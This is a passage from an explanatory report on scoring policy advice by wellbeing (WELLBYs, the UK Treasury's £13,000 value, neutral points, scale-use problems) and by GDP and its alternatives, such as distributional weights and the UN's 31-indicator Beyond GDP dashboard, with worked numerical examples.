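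Even a good trial can leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers randomly assign 250 people to the scheme and 250 to a waiting list, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the estimated effect is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, or −50 to 650 WELLBYs for 500 people over two years. The Treasury tells analysts to test their conclusions against both this interval and the range of money values, and in this example the interval matters far more.

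The length of the effect matters as much as its size. If the 0.3 points faded steadily to nothing over the two years, the scheme would produce 150 WELLBYs instead of 300. Analysts also discount later years, and the 2021 guidance set a rate of 1.5% a year for wellbeing, compared with NICE's usual 3.5%. The choice of rate hardly matters over two years, but a benefit thirty years away counts for 0.64 of its full value at 1.5% and 0.36 at 3.5%. Effects on other people also belong in the total, since counselling one partner in a couple, for example, may improve the other's wellbeing.

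One way to test the final figure is to value the same thing by another method. The Treasury gives the example of Anglian Water, a water company that commissioned a study of how floods had affected its customers' life satisfaction. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the study's results imply that sewage flooding inside a home does about £145,000 of harm per property. When researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of such floods, the answers implied about £101,500. The life satisfaction figure was also higher for the other two kinds of flood in the study. The Treasury suggests the figures may differ because people who have been through a flood are reporting something different from people who imagine a small risk of one. The analysts also conceded that factors missing from their data could have affected the result. Both methods did rank the same kind of flood as the worst.

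Suppose the befriending scheme costs £1.5 million. Its benefits are 2.6 times its costs, but an adviser who reports only this leaves out that the same money might do more elsewhere. By coincidence, £13,000 is also roughly what the health service spends to produce one more QALY, according to the estimate that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite. The government's conversion, explained below, treats a QALY as 7 WELLBYs, so the health service produces a WELLBY for about £1,900. At that rate, £1.5 million would produce about 800 WELLBYs in the health service, compared with 300 from the scheme.

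### How the government arrived at £13,000

The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), published alongside the guidance, derives the £13,000 figure as the midpoint between two estimates, rounded to £10,000 and £16,000.

The lower estimate comes from the value of a QALY. In cost-benefit analysis, government departments value a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 after adjusting for inflation and economic growth to 2019. This is much higher than NICE's threshold because it represents what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives and health. To convert it to a WELLBY value, the officials who wrote the paper placed both ends of the QALY scale on the life satisfaction scale. They put full health at 8, about the average that people with no health problems report, and assumed that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY then spans 7 points, so a WELLBY is worth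 £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

The upper estimate comes from a study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which 282 people each made ten choices that revealed how they traded income against life satisfaction. He assumed that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra pound matters less the more a person already has:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Under this formula, an extra £1 of income adds b ÷ income points, so one point is worth income ÷ b pounds. Fujiwara's b was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The officials converted it to 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio between the numbers of possible answers. With average earnings of £30,673, a point is then worth about £15,600. Multiplying by 10/6, the ratio between the numbers of steps, would have given about £14,700.

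Other evidence would have led to a much higher figure. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that b was between 0.35 and 0.50 in the long run. At 0.35, one point of life satisfaction for one year is worth about £80,000, more than the government's value for a year of life. The value is this high because when extra money raises satisfaction only a little, it takes a lot of money to match one point. The officials objected that lottery wins are large gains, not trades that people choose to make, and that long-run effects may not reflect what people would pay now. They also wanted a value consistent with those the government already used.

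That last requirement limits what the number can be used to check. If a WELLBY analysis and a QALY analysis of the same programme give similar benefits in pounds, they agree partly because of the requirement. The method is also in tension with one of the main arguments for asking people about their satisfaction, which is that they are bad at predicting what will make them happy. The pound value of a WELLBY depends on what people say or show that they would pay, and that involves the same kind of prediction.

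The recommended value of a WELLBY has not changed since 2021. *The Green Book* (2026), the government's main guide to appraising public spending, was rewritten in February 2026 but still refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June whether she planned to update that guidance. She promised a meeting with a minister but announced no update. An analyst should therefore start from £13,000 and raise it from 2019 prices to those of the year in question. The 1.5% discount rate is less safe to copy, because *The Green Book* changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026.

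### Trusting people's judgment of their own lives

Anyone who scores advice in WELLBYs accepts that people are good judges of how their own lives are going. The method is attractive because no official has to decide how much friendship matters compared with income or health. Each person weighs these from experience and gives the result as one number.

Someone can be satisfied with their life because they don't know an important fact, such as that their husband is deceiving them or that their employer is about to close. People can also be satisfied because they have never had the chance to want anything else. Answers to life satisfaction questions also vary with a person's mood and with the question that came just before.

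People also sometimes value other things besides satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of options, such as a well-paid job with less sleep and a worse-paid job with more. Respondents usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions, which a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain. Someone who knowingly gives up some satisfaction to look after a sick parent has not necessarily made a mistake, even though the choice lowers their life satisfaction score.

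### Where a life stops being worth extending

To compare saving lives with improving them, an analyst needs a neutral point, the score at which living longer counts as neither good nor bad for the person. An extra year at a life satisfaction of 6 is worth 6 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but only 1 if it is 5.

There is little evidence on where the neutral point lies. The UK government's paper cites a small British study in which people put it at about 2, and the economists Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel use that number. The officials preferred 1, partly because many more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide. This argument is weak because people can keep going for the sake of their families, or in the hope that things will improve, without thinking that their present life is good for them. A neutral point of 2 would raise the lower estimate for a WELLBY from £10,000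 to about £11,700.

In the managers' budget example, the cancer medicine would help 150 people and the therapy service 4,000. Suppose the cancer patients rate their lives at 6, and therapy raises its patients' satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year. The table shows the WELLBYs from each option if the medicine adds six months of life and if it adds two years.

| Neutral point | Medicine, six more months | Medicine, two more years | Therapy |
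|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 75 | 300 | 1,200 |

If the medicine adds six months, therapy scores higher wherever the neutral point lies, so the managers don't need to decide where it lies. If the medicine adds two years, it scores higher with a neutral point of 0 or 1, the options tie at 2, and therapy scores higher above that. An adviser that recommends therapy in the second case has taken a position on the neutral point, even if it doesn't mention one.

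The same problem affects charity evaluation. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that ranks charities by WELLBYs per dollar, compared StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depressed women in Africa, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. *The Elephant in the Bednet* (2022) found that the bed nets could be anywhere from one-twelfth to 1.3 times as cost-effective as the therapy, depending on assumptions about the neutral point and how bad death is for the person who dies. The institute has since lowered its estimate for StrongMinds, so the ratios are out of date, but the range shows how much these assumptions matter.

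### Getting used to hardship

People adapt to many changes. HM Treasury cites studies that found that people adapt to promotion, divorce and regular medical treatment. They adapt much less to unemployment, noise or bad working conditions, and tend not to adapt to things that keep drawing their attention. These findings help programme planners judge which benefits are likely to last.

Life satisfaction scores also raise a value question. Suppose an accident leaves a man unable to walk, and his life satisfaction drops from 8 to 4 and then climbs to 7 over three years. Like the patients who rate their own health, he may have recovered his wellbeing or lowered his hopes. He may also feel no better than he did in the first year but mean something different by a 7, because he now compares himself with other patients instead of his old self. The scores would be the same in all three cases, but most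 of us would call only the first a real recovery.

The economist Amartya Sen has long objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction or desire, because people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to want little and take pleasure in small comforts. A planner who trusted their ratings would conclude that they needed little help. One reply is that overruling someone's view of their own life requires another standard, which somebody else has to choose. An evaluator can compromise by using the ratings where people have had real alternatives and looking separately at income, health and freedom where they have not.

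Adaptation also changes how the score treats disabled people. The two 40-year-olds in the earlier example will each live another twenty years if treated, one in full health and one using a wheelchair. Saving them is worth 20 and 12 QALYs respectively. If they rate their lives at 8 and 7, and the neutral point is 1, saving them is worth 140 and 120 WELLBYs. The wheelchair user's life then counts for 86% as much as the other, compared with 60% in QALYs. But a complete cure would gain only 1 WELLBY a year, which at 7 WELLBYs per QALY is worth 0.14 QALYs, compared with 0.4 in the QALY calculation. Life satisfaction therefore gives disabled people more priority than QALYs do when they need rescue but less when they need a cure, so the trade-off between rescue and treatment remains.

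This also casts doubt on the conversion of one QALY into 7 WELLBYs. ONS figures put average life satisfaction at just over 8 for people who say their health is very good, and around 5 for those who say it is very bad. If a treatment took someone from very bad health to very good, and a value set scored this as 0.8 QALYs a year, the conversion would give 5.6 WELLBYs, but the survey gap suggests about 3. The true figure could differ, because the survey compares different people rather than following one person through a cure. Still, an analyst who converts between the two scores should expect them to differ for severe illness.

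### Are the steps equal?

Adding up WELLBYs treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 7 to 8. If one programme moves ten people from 3 to 4 and another moves eleven from 7 to 8, the second scores higher, with 11 WELLBYs to 10.

The government's WELLBY value is the same wherever a person starts on the scale, which is open to two objections. The factual objection is that the step from 3 to 4 might be a bigger improvement in how people feel than a step higher up the scale. The moral objection is that, even if the improvements are equal, we might think that people at 3 should come first. Better measurement could answer the first objection but not the second. Officials admit that the value gives no extra weight to people with low wellbeing, and say that other parts of an appraisal deal with that, mostly in words.

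Bond and Lang (2019) pressed the factual objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, starting from the fact that survey answers rank feelings but do not show the distances between them. Suppose ten people in programme A all end up at 6, while in programme B, with ten similar people, five end up at 4 and five at 7. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so A looks better. Now suppose that people who answer 7 feel much better than those who answer 6, so that a 7 should count as 9 on a scale of real feelings, while 4 and 6 stay the same. A still averages 6, but B now averages 6.5. Both scales keep the answers in the same order, and the answers alone can't show which scale is right.

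Relabelling can't always reverse a ranking. If B had left five people at 4 and five at 6, none of its participants would score higher than A's, and no labels that kept the order could put B ahead. But Bond and Lang point out that even a ranking like this isn't secure in real surveys, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Two people who both answer 6 may not feel the same, and someone who gives the top answer could in principle feel far better than the number suggests. Without further assumptions, survey answers can almost never show which group is happier on average.

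Economists usually get around this by assuming that feelings follow a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang proved that this fixes the ranking only if the spread is exactly the same in both groups. Suppose group A has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has an average of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. We can relabel every feeling x as e^(cx), where c is a positive number. This keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with average μ and standard deviation σ now has an average of

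e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

B's wider spread gives it more people at the top, where the stretching has the most effect, so it overtakes A once c exceeds 2 × (6 − 5.8) ÷ (1.5² − 1²) = 0.32. If A had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the ranking instead. Bond and Lang applied this kind of relabelling to the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the claim that countries don't get happier as they get richer, and reversed each one.

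### How much relabelling would it take?

A reversal is only worrying if the new labels are believable. In the example with the two bell curves, c = 0.32 means that the step from 7 to 8 is worth 3.6 times as much as the step from 3 to 4, which many people would find hard to accept. But if the averages had been 6 and 5.95, any c above 0.08 would reverse the ranking, and the upper step would only have to be worth about 1.4 times the lower one. It's reasonable to trust a large difference between two programmes and to distrust a small one, especially when one programme's results are much more spread out.

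In *How Much Can We Learn from Happiness Data?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) calculated how unevenly people would have to use the scale for the estimated effects of things like income or unemployment to change sign. They concluded that reversals often require very uneven use and are sometimes impossible. This supports the direction of an effect more than its size. WELLBY totals depend on size, which moderate relabelling of the scale can change without reversing the effect.

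*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares people's ratings with what happened to them later, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, in some cases for decades. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and those who gave lower ratings to their health were more likely to end up in hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point drop raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount anywhere on the scale.

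If an answer of 7 really stood for 9, we might expect a bend in the line relating satisfaction scores to the chance of leaving a job. But a straight line doesn't strictly prove that the steps on the scale are equal, because the chance of leaving could depend on real feelings in a curved way, and people's use of the scale could be curved in a way that cancels this out. Bond and Lang's proof still holds, since behaviour reflects both relationships together. The cancelling would have to happen for jobs, partners and homes in three countries, which seems unlikely.

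Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, also used how long people take to answer. People respond more slowly when their feelings are near the border between two answers than when they are well inside one answer's range. Response times therefore give some information about the distances that the answers leave out. They rejected the usual bell-curve assumptions in some cases but found that the conventional conclusions mostly held.

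Another option is to compare medians, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. If the median person in group A feels better than the median person in group B, relabelling can't change that, because it never changes people's order. But a planner can't get a WELLBY total from medians, and the median health weights that Manski and Mullahy discuss have the same limitation.

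### Does your 6 mean the same as mine?

Even if each person's steps are equal, two people may use the scale differently. One may avoid extreme answers and stay between 5 and 8, while another uses everything from 1 to 10. We can write a person's answer as

answer = shift + stretch × feeling

Comparing the same person before and after a programme removes the shift, which is part of both answers, but not the stretch. Random assignment helps within a trial, since both groups will contain a similar mix of people, but not when an analyst compares two trials with different kinds of participant.

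Suppose a programme for pensioners raises life satisfaction by 0.30 and a programme for students raises it by 0.36. If students spread their answers 1.3 times as widely as pensioners, the students' gain is only 0.36 ÷ 1.3 = 0.28 on the pensioners' scale, so the pensioners' programme is better. Differences in how individuals use the scale would mostly cancel out in large groups if they were random, but they might follow age, education or culture.

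Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use rating scales differently in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked about 3,350 people recruited online to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle on the screen is. If two people give the same circle different ratings, the difference must come from how they perceive it or how they use the scale. The researchers found large differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Using these answers to adjust people's wellbeing ratings changed the results of some standard analyses but not others. The adjustment assumes that people rate their lives in the same way that they rate circles and other test items, which nobody can fully verify. But an evaluator comparing programmes for very different groups could add a few such questions to a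 survey at little cost.

### What life satisfaction picks up

Defenders of the score, such as the economist Richard Layard, accept that it is imperfect but point to what the alternatives leave out. Loneliness has no market price and no dimension of its own on the EQ-5D. Without a number for it, analysts can easily treat it as worth nothing in a business case. The UK government's paper lists loneliness, social relations and trust among the things that clearly matter for wellbeing but lack money values, and suggests using life satisfaction to include them.

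QALYs may also underweight mental illness, because anxiety and depression share one dimension of the EQ-5D, and people who have never been depressed may underestimate how bad it is and how little a person adapts to it. *The Origins of Happiness* (Clark, Flèche, Layard and colleagues, 2018) estimates that ending depression and anxiety would reduce misery, meaning very low life satisfaction, by about 20%, and ending poverty by about 5%. These estimates come from statistical associations, so they are not forecasts of what any policy would achieve. Depression is also partly defined by feeling bad about one's life, so we should expect it to predict low satisfaction better than income does. Even so, someone who uses only QALYs or GDP could easily miss how much of the worst unhappiness is among people with mental illness.

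Layard, Frijters and others want to go further and judge all government spending by WELLBYs per pound. Departments would fund the policies that gained the most WELLBYs for the money. The cost per WELLBY of the last policy funded would show how much society pays for one, so no money value would have to be set in advance. They also allow for giving extra weight to the least satisfied. The officials rejected this as the basis of their guidance because it would change how the whole budget is allocated and because many policies have no wellbeing evidence yet, but they thought it could work in areas where that evidence is good.

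The Treasury warns that life satisfaction scores are unlikely to register small changes in risk, such as a marginal improvement in road safety, or things that people value without using, such as a distant forest. A single enjoyable event may not change how people rate their lives as a whole. The low value given to work is harder to defend, because unemployment is one of the things known to harm life satisfaction most. At £13,000 per WELLBY, moving into a job is worth only about £7,000 a year. That is less than the wage, but studies have found that the wellbeing benefits of having a job are worth more than the pay. The Treasury acknowledges that its valuation may be too low here.

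People who agree on the score can still reach very different totals. In 2023 GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, reviewed the Happier Lives Institute's work on the therapy charity StrongMinds. The institute had ranked StrongMinds above several charities GiveWell favoured, but GiveWell estimated that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as the programmes it was then funding at the margin. Much of the gap came from disagreements about how long the benefits of therapy last, how much they spread to the rest of the household, and how far to trust the trials. These disagreements are mostly factual, so better trials could narrow them without anyone changing their view of what a good life is.

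## Scoring advice by its effect on GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP mostly from records of what people sold, earned and spent, without asking anyone how healthy or satisfied they are. This avoids the problems of asking people to judge imagined illnesses or use rating scales that people interpret differently, but the records are a poor guide to how well people are living.

### What GDP adds up

Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1, the miller sells flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells bread to a shopper for £5. Adding up all three sales would give £8 and count the wheat three times. Statisticians therefore count only the bread, the final product. They get the same £5 by adding up what each business contributed: £1 from the farmer, £1 from the miller and £3 from the baker. They can also add up the wages and profits that the three businesses paid out. The best-known version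 adds up spending:

GDP = household spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending, they subtract imports because the spending totals already include things made in other countries. To compare years, they remove the effect of inflation, and to compare countries, they usually divide by population and adjust for differences in prices.

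GDP includes some things that have no market price. Statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, and usually value public services such as state schools at what they cost to run. An international handbook, the System of National Accounts, sets out these rules.

### Estimating a policy's effect

A policy's effect on GDP is the difference between GDP with it and GDP without it. For a small programme, analysts usually start with the people it affects. Suppose a trial shows that therapy would put 200 of the 4,000 patients in the managers' example into work for a year, and that each would add £40,000 to what their employer produces. The total would be £8 million, or £6 million if a quarter of them took jobs that somebody else would have filled. The cancer medicine would add very little, because few people with advanced cancer go back to work. Curing a retired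 person's depression would also add nothing to GDP unless it led them to work or spend more.

The £5 million budget enters GDP too. If it pays therapists, it adds £5 million to government spending. If it buys an imported medicine, it adds £5 million to both government spending and imports, and GDP doesn't change because imports are subtracted. But if the therapists would otherwise have worked elsewhere, the country loses that work, and the analyst should count only the difference between what they add to GDP in the two jobs.

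The £6 million gain would be undetectable in the national accounts because it is only 0.0002% of Britain's GDP of about £3 trillion, far smaller than the routine revisions to the published figures. Anyone can look up GDP for free, but a policy's effect on GDP is always an estimate that somebody has to check.

When a policy affects a whole country, analysts have no unaffected group within it to use as a comparison. One method is to find a mix of other countries whose GDP moved in step with this country's before the policy, and to treat the gap that opens afterwards as the effect. This goes wrong if something else happened to the country at the same time. Another method is to write equations for how households, firms and the government behave, and solve them with and without the policy. The answer then depends on the assumptions in the equations. For example, a reform that raises GDP by 0.1%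 once leaves it 0.1% higher in thirty years, but one that adds 0.1 percentage points to growth every year leaves it about 3% higher. An adviser who claims that a reform "adds 0.1% to growth" should say whether they mean a one-off rise in GDP or faster growth every year.

### Why people reach for it

*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, accepts that GDP's narrowness is also a strength. GDP is a single figure that is easy to communicate and to compare between countries and years. Governments publish it every quarter, while several of the group's recommended alternatives arrive two to four years late. Common rules for calculating GDP also make it harder for governments to choose a flattering method, although officials with growth targets have sometimes inflated the figures.

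GDP per head also correlates with things people care about. Life expectancy is in the low sixties in countries with a price-adjusted GDP per head of about $2,000 a year, and in the low eighties in countries with about $64,000. That is five doublings, so each doubling of GDP per head is associated with about four more years of life. Average life satisfaction rises over the same range from about 4 out of 10 to about 7, or roughly 0.6 points per doubling.

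These comparisons don't show how much growth would help a particular country. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes accounted for only 10% to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest seemed to come from advances such as vaccines and insecticides, which poor countries could use without becoming rich. There are also large exceptions among rich countries. Americans produce about one and a half times as much per person as Spaniards but die about five years younger.

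Income is more weakly linked to life satisfaction among individuals than between countries. *The Easterlin paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2024) used surveys from more than 150 countries and found that, other things equal, one unit of log income (multiplying income by about 2.7) raises wellbeing by 0.4 points on a 0 to 10 scale. Doubling income therefore adds 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.28 points. This is about half the gap between one country and another twice as rich, which suggests that part of that gap comes from other advantages of rich countries, such as better health or more reliable institutions, and shouldn't be credited to income.

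### Does growth raise satisfaction over time?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer countries tend to be happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that countries do not become happier in the long run as their economies grow. The economist Moses Abramovitz named this the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to *Richard A. Easterlin*, a memoir by O'Connor (2026). Easterlin later called China the most striking case, because its real GDP per head had quadrupled in two decades without any improvement in life satisfaction.

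The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with others. A 10% pay rise makes you feel better off if nobody else gets one, but if everyone does, you are no further ahead of your neighbours. People may also get used to a higher income. Under either explanation, richer people can be more satisfied than poorer people while growth does little for average satisfaction.

Other economists reject the Easterlin paradox. Justin Wolfers and Betsey Stevenson found that life satisfaction rises with economic development. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, Wolfers dismisses Easterlin's reply as "a new mishmash of statistics".

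The dispute has lasted partly because the effect would be small even if growth raised satisfaction as much as comparisons between individuals suggest. Ten years of growth at 2% a year raises log income by 0.2, which at 0.4 points per unit of log income would raise satisfaction by 0.08 points. If two surveys ten years apart each cover 1,000 people, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the change is about 0.09, so a decade of data from one country can't settle the question. Longer periods are more informative. American GDP per head has more than doubled since the early 1970s, while average happiness has stayed flat or fallen a little, which is hard to reconcile with a steady effect. One reply is that a large share of the growth went to the highest earners.

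People may also use the scale differently over time. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026) describes work by Prati and Senik, who noticed that people looking back usually say their lives have improved, although the scores they give at the time stay the same. When Prati and Senik added up these remembered improvements for the United States, average satisfaction rose about as fast as GDP. But memories are also unreliable, and people who know they earn more may assume they are happier.

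This dispute greatly affects the score of any advice about growth. Suppose a reform would raise every British person's income by 1% and GDP by about £30 billion a year. If the 0.4 figure holds over time, each person's life satisfaction rises by 0.004 points. For 69 million people that is 276,000 WELLBYs a year, worth about £3.6 billion at £13,000 each. If Easterlin is right, the long-run gain is close to zero. Even £3.6 billion is only about an eighth of the GDP gain. Much of the gap arises because the income study behind the Treasury's upper estimate of a WELLBY's value found an effect about five times as strong as 0.4.

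### The value judgments in a market price

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) quotes the warning and says that governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number.

Using GDP as a welfare score means accepting that things are worth what buyers pay for them, so £10 of cigarettes counts for as much as £10 of vegetables. Like life satisfaction, it appeals because no official has to decide what is good for people. But what someone will pay depends on what they can afford, so a rich person's mild wish can count for more than a poor person's urgent need. Many things are also free. The UN group points out that GDP struggles to capture free digital services, which are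 a growing share of the economy.

GDP also leaves out most unpaid work. If two neighbours each look after their own children, that care adds nothing to GDP. If each pays the other £20,000 a year to look after the other's children, GDP rises by £40,000, although the children receive the same amount of care. GDP omits leisure too, so if everybody gives up a week's holiday to work, GDP rises and nothing is subtracted for the lost holiday.

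Katrín Jakobsdóttir and Nicola Sturgeon, former leaders of the Icelandic and Scottish governments, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026) that GDP rises when people cut down a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when they leave a forest standing. If a country sells £1 billion of timber, its GDP includes the sale but not the loss of the trees. The UN group gives a similar example from Eastern Africa, where GDP per head rose from $509 to $846 while an index of how much of the natural ecosystem survives fell from 73% to 68%.

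However, the rules exist because economists want GDP to show when a recession starts or when spending is outrunning production, and including a large estimate for the value of housework would make both harder to see. Housework also has no observed price, so two reasonable methods could give very different totals. The 2025 revision of the national accounts pays more attention to sustainability, but Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) report that it keeps broader measures of progress out of the core accounts.

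### Ireland's 26% growth

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015. The American economist Paul Krugman called this "leprechaun economics". Employment had grown by 2% to 3%.

Most of the jump in Irish GDP came from a few multinational companies that had moved ownership of patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries. Aircraft leasing companies had also moved planes onto their Irish books. When a factory in another country made goods for an Irish subsidiary that owned the patents and the goods, statisticians counted the sales as Irish exports. This was correct under international rules, but much of the profit belonged to foreign shareholders.

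Irish residents gained something, because the government collected about €2 billion more in corporation tax that year. But GDP rose by more than €60 billion. An analyst who used GDP to score the advice to attract these companies would have given it a score about thirty times the gain in tax revenue.

The office responded by publishing modified gross national income, which removes most of these effects and was only a little over half of GDP in 2022. An evaluator can use it to avoid this mistake for Ireland, but the same problem could affect any small country where multinationals book profits. Household disposable income, the money people have to spend or save after taxes and benefits, is a safer measure of whether residents are better off.

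### Whose pounds count?

When analysts add up GDP, they count every pound the same, whoever receives it. But an extra £1,000 makes a much bigger difference to someone with an income of £10,000 than to someone with £100,000. If satisfaction depends on log income, the gains are:

ln(11,000 ÷ 10,000) = 0.095

ln(101,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.010

At 0.4 points of life satisfaction per unit of log income, the poorer person gains 0.038 points, almost ten times the richer person's 0.004.

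Analysts can build this into a score with distributional weights, which multiply each pound by a number that depends on the income of the person who gets it. A common formula is

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^η

where η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. At η = 0 every pound counts the same. At η = 1 the weights match the logarithm.

Suppose the median income is £30,000, and a government is choosing between a programme that gives £1 million in total to people on £10,000 and one that gives £12 million in total to people on £100,000.

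| η | Weight at £10,000 | Weight at £100,000 | Weighted gain, £1 million to low earners | Weighted gain, £12 million to high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £1.0 million | £12.0 million |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | £3.0 million | £3.6 million |
| 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.21 | £4.2 million | £2.5 million |
| 2 | 9 | 0.09 | £9.0 million | £1.1 million |

The programme for high earners ranks above the alternative at η = 1 but below it at η = 1.3. The British Treasury has long used 1.3. The Biden administration suggested 1.4 in its version of Circular A-4, the American government's guide to cost-benefit analysis, but the Trump administration withdrew that version in 2025. Economists estimate η from evidence such as how people save and how much risk they accept, and the estimates vary enough to change which programme ranks higher. An evaluator should therefore find the value of η at which the ranking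 flips, here 1.08, and ask whether η is clearly above or below it.

These weights deal only with how much a pound is worth to the person who gets it. Fleurbaey points out that the British and American guides stop there, which makes them utilitarian, because they give no extra priority to people whose lives are going badly. He suggests measuring society's welfare by the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everybody had it:

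W = (average of u^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

Here u is each person's wellbeing and ρ (rho) is how much the planner dislikes inequality. Suppose two people have wellbeing of 2 and 8. At ρ = 0, W is the average, 5. As ρ approaches 1, W approaches 4, and at ρ = 2 it is 3.2. A planner with ρ = 2 would prefer both people at 3.5 to one at 2 and the other at 8, although this lowers the total from 10 to 7. Better data could narrow the range for η but cannot determine which ρ a planner should use.

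### Adding longer lives and leisure

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality in one figure, consumption-equivalent welfare. A country's figure is the share of American consumption that would make living as a random person in the United States as attractive as living as a random person in that country.

In the mid-2000s French GDP per head was about 67% of the American level, but French welfare on this measure was about 92%. French people lived longer, had more leisure and shared consumption more equally. Jones and Klenow found that welfare and GDP per head were closely correlated across countries but often differed greatly for particular countries, and that life expectancy was the most important reason for the differences.

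The measure includes value judgments that GDP doesn't. With logarithmic preferences, unequal consumption lowers welfare by half the variance of log consumption. The loss is 0.18 in a country where log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, and 0.125 in one where it is 0.5. The difference is worth about as much as 5.5% more consumption. This assumes that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much (η = 1).

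To value longer lives, Jones and Klenow had to decide how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption. They chose a value that made the remaining life of a 40-year-old American worth about $6 million, based on what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. This choice also sets the level of consumption below which living longer isn't worthwhile, which is the neutral point problem again. They applied the same preferences to every country, and under those preferences an extra year counts for less where people consume less. Some readers will think a year of life in Malawi should count for as much as a year in France.

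### Thirty-one indicators

There have been many attempts to improve on GDP. Bizikova and colleagues mention the Measure of Economic Welfare, by William Nordhaus and James Tobin, and an index by Herman Daly and John Cobb that accounted for income distribution and the loss of natural resources. The best-known alternative is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy with equal weights. Fleurbaey says the weights are equal only because the index's designers had no reason to make them unequal.

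The UN group's proposal, published on 7 May 2026, recommends a dashboard of 31 separate indicators that governments would report alongside GDP. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, including conflict deaths and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen cover people's present wellbeing, including disposable income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness and life satisfaction. Six cover poverty and inequality, and six cover what a country is leaving to the future, from its buildings and machines to its natural resources and people's trust in each other. About half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on. The dashboard includes the share of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work, but does not give that work a monetary value.

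The group also considered a headline number to go with the dashboard but couldn't agree on one. One option in its report adjusts disposable income per head up or down according to how equal the country is. The other also subtracts something when health, the environment or another part of life falls below a benchmark. A separate World Economic Forum (2026) proposal would combine GDP with an index of living standards.

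Governments are now negotiating over the proposal. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions for a discussion paper circulated on 4 September. According to the paper, some contributors want no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. On 10 November the UN announced that the talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, starting with thematic meetings and leading to negotiations over a General Assembly resolution. States have not yet agreed to adopt the 31 indicators, but some already use similar data. According to IISD's *Beyond GDP* (2026), a report on a UN event in July, Mexico has linked its existing data to 21 of the 31, and Britain reports on 59 indicators of its own.

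### Ranking options with a dashboard

Suppose a council can build a link road or open a network of community centres. The road would raise disposable income by £200 per resident a year and leave loneliness unchanged. The centres would raise income by £50 and cut the share of residents who often feel lonely by two percentage points. The road does better on income and the centres do better on loneliness, so a table of the two effects can't show which is better overall. The UN group accepts that a dashboard has this limit. The council could choose without weights if one option did best on every indicator, but adding 29 more indicators would usually make that less likely.

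If the council picks the centres, it gives up £150 per resident for a two-point cut in loneliness, so it has valued each point at £75 or more. If it later refuses a scheme to cut loneliness by another point at a cost of £60 per resident, its choices conflict, unless something else differs between the two cases. Fleurbaey argues more generally that anyone who decides consistently from a dashboard must be ranking combinations of indicators, and that a formula can represent the ranking. People who use a dashboard without weights therefore still make trade-offs, but nobody else can see how.

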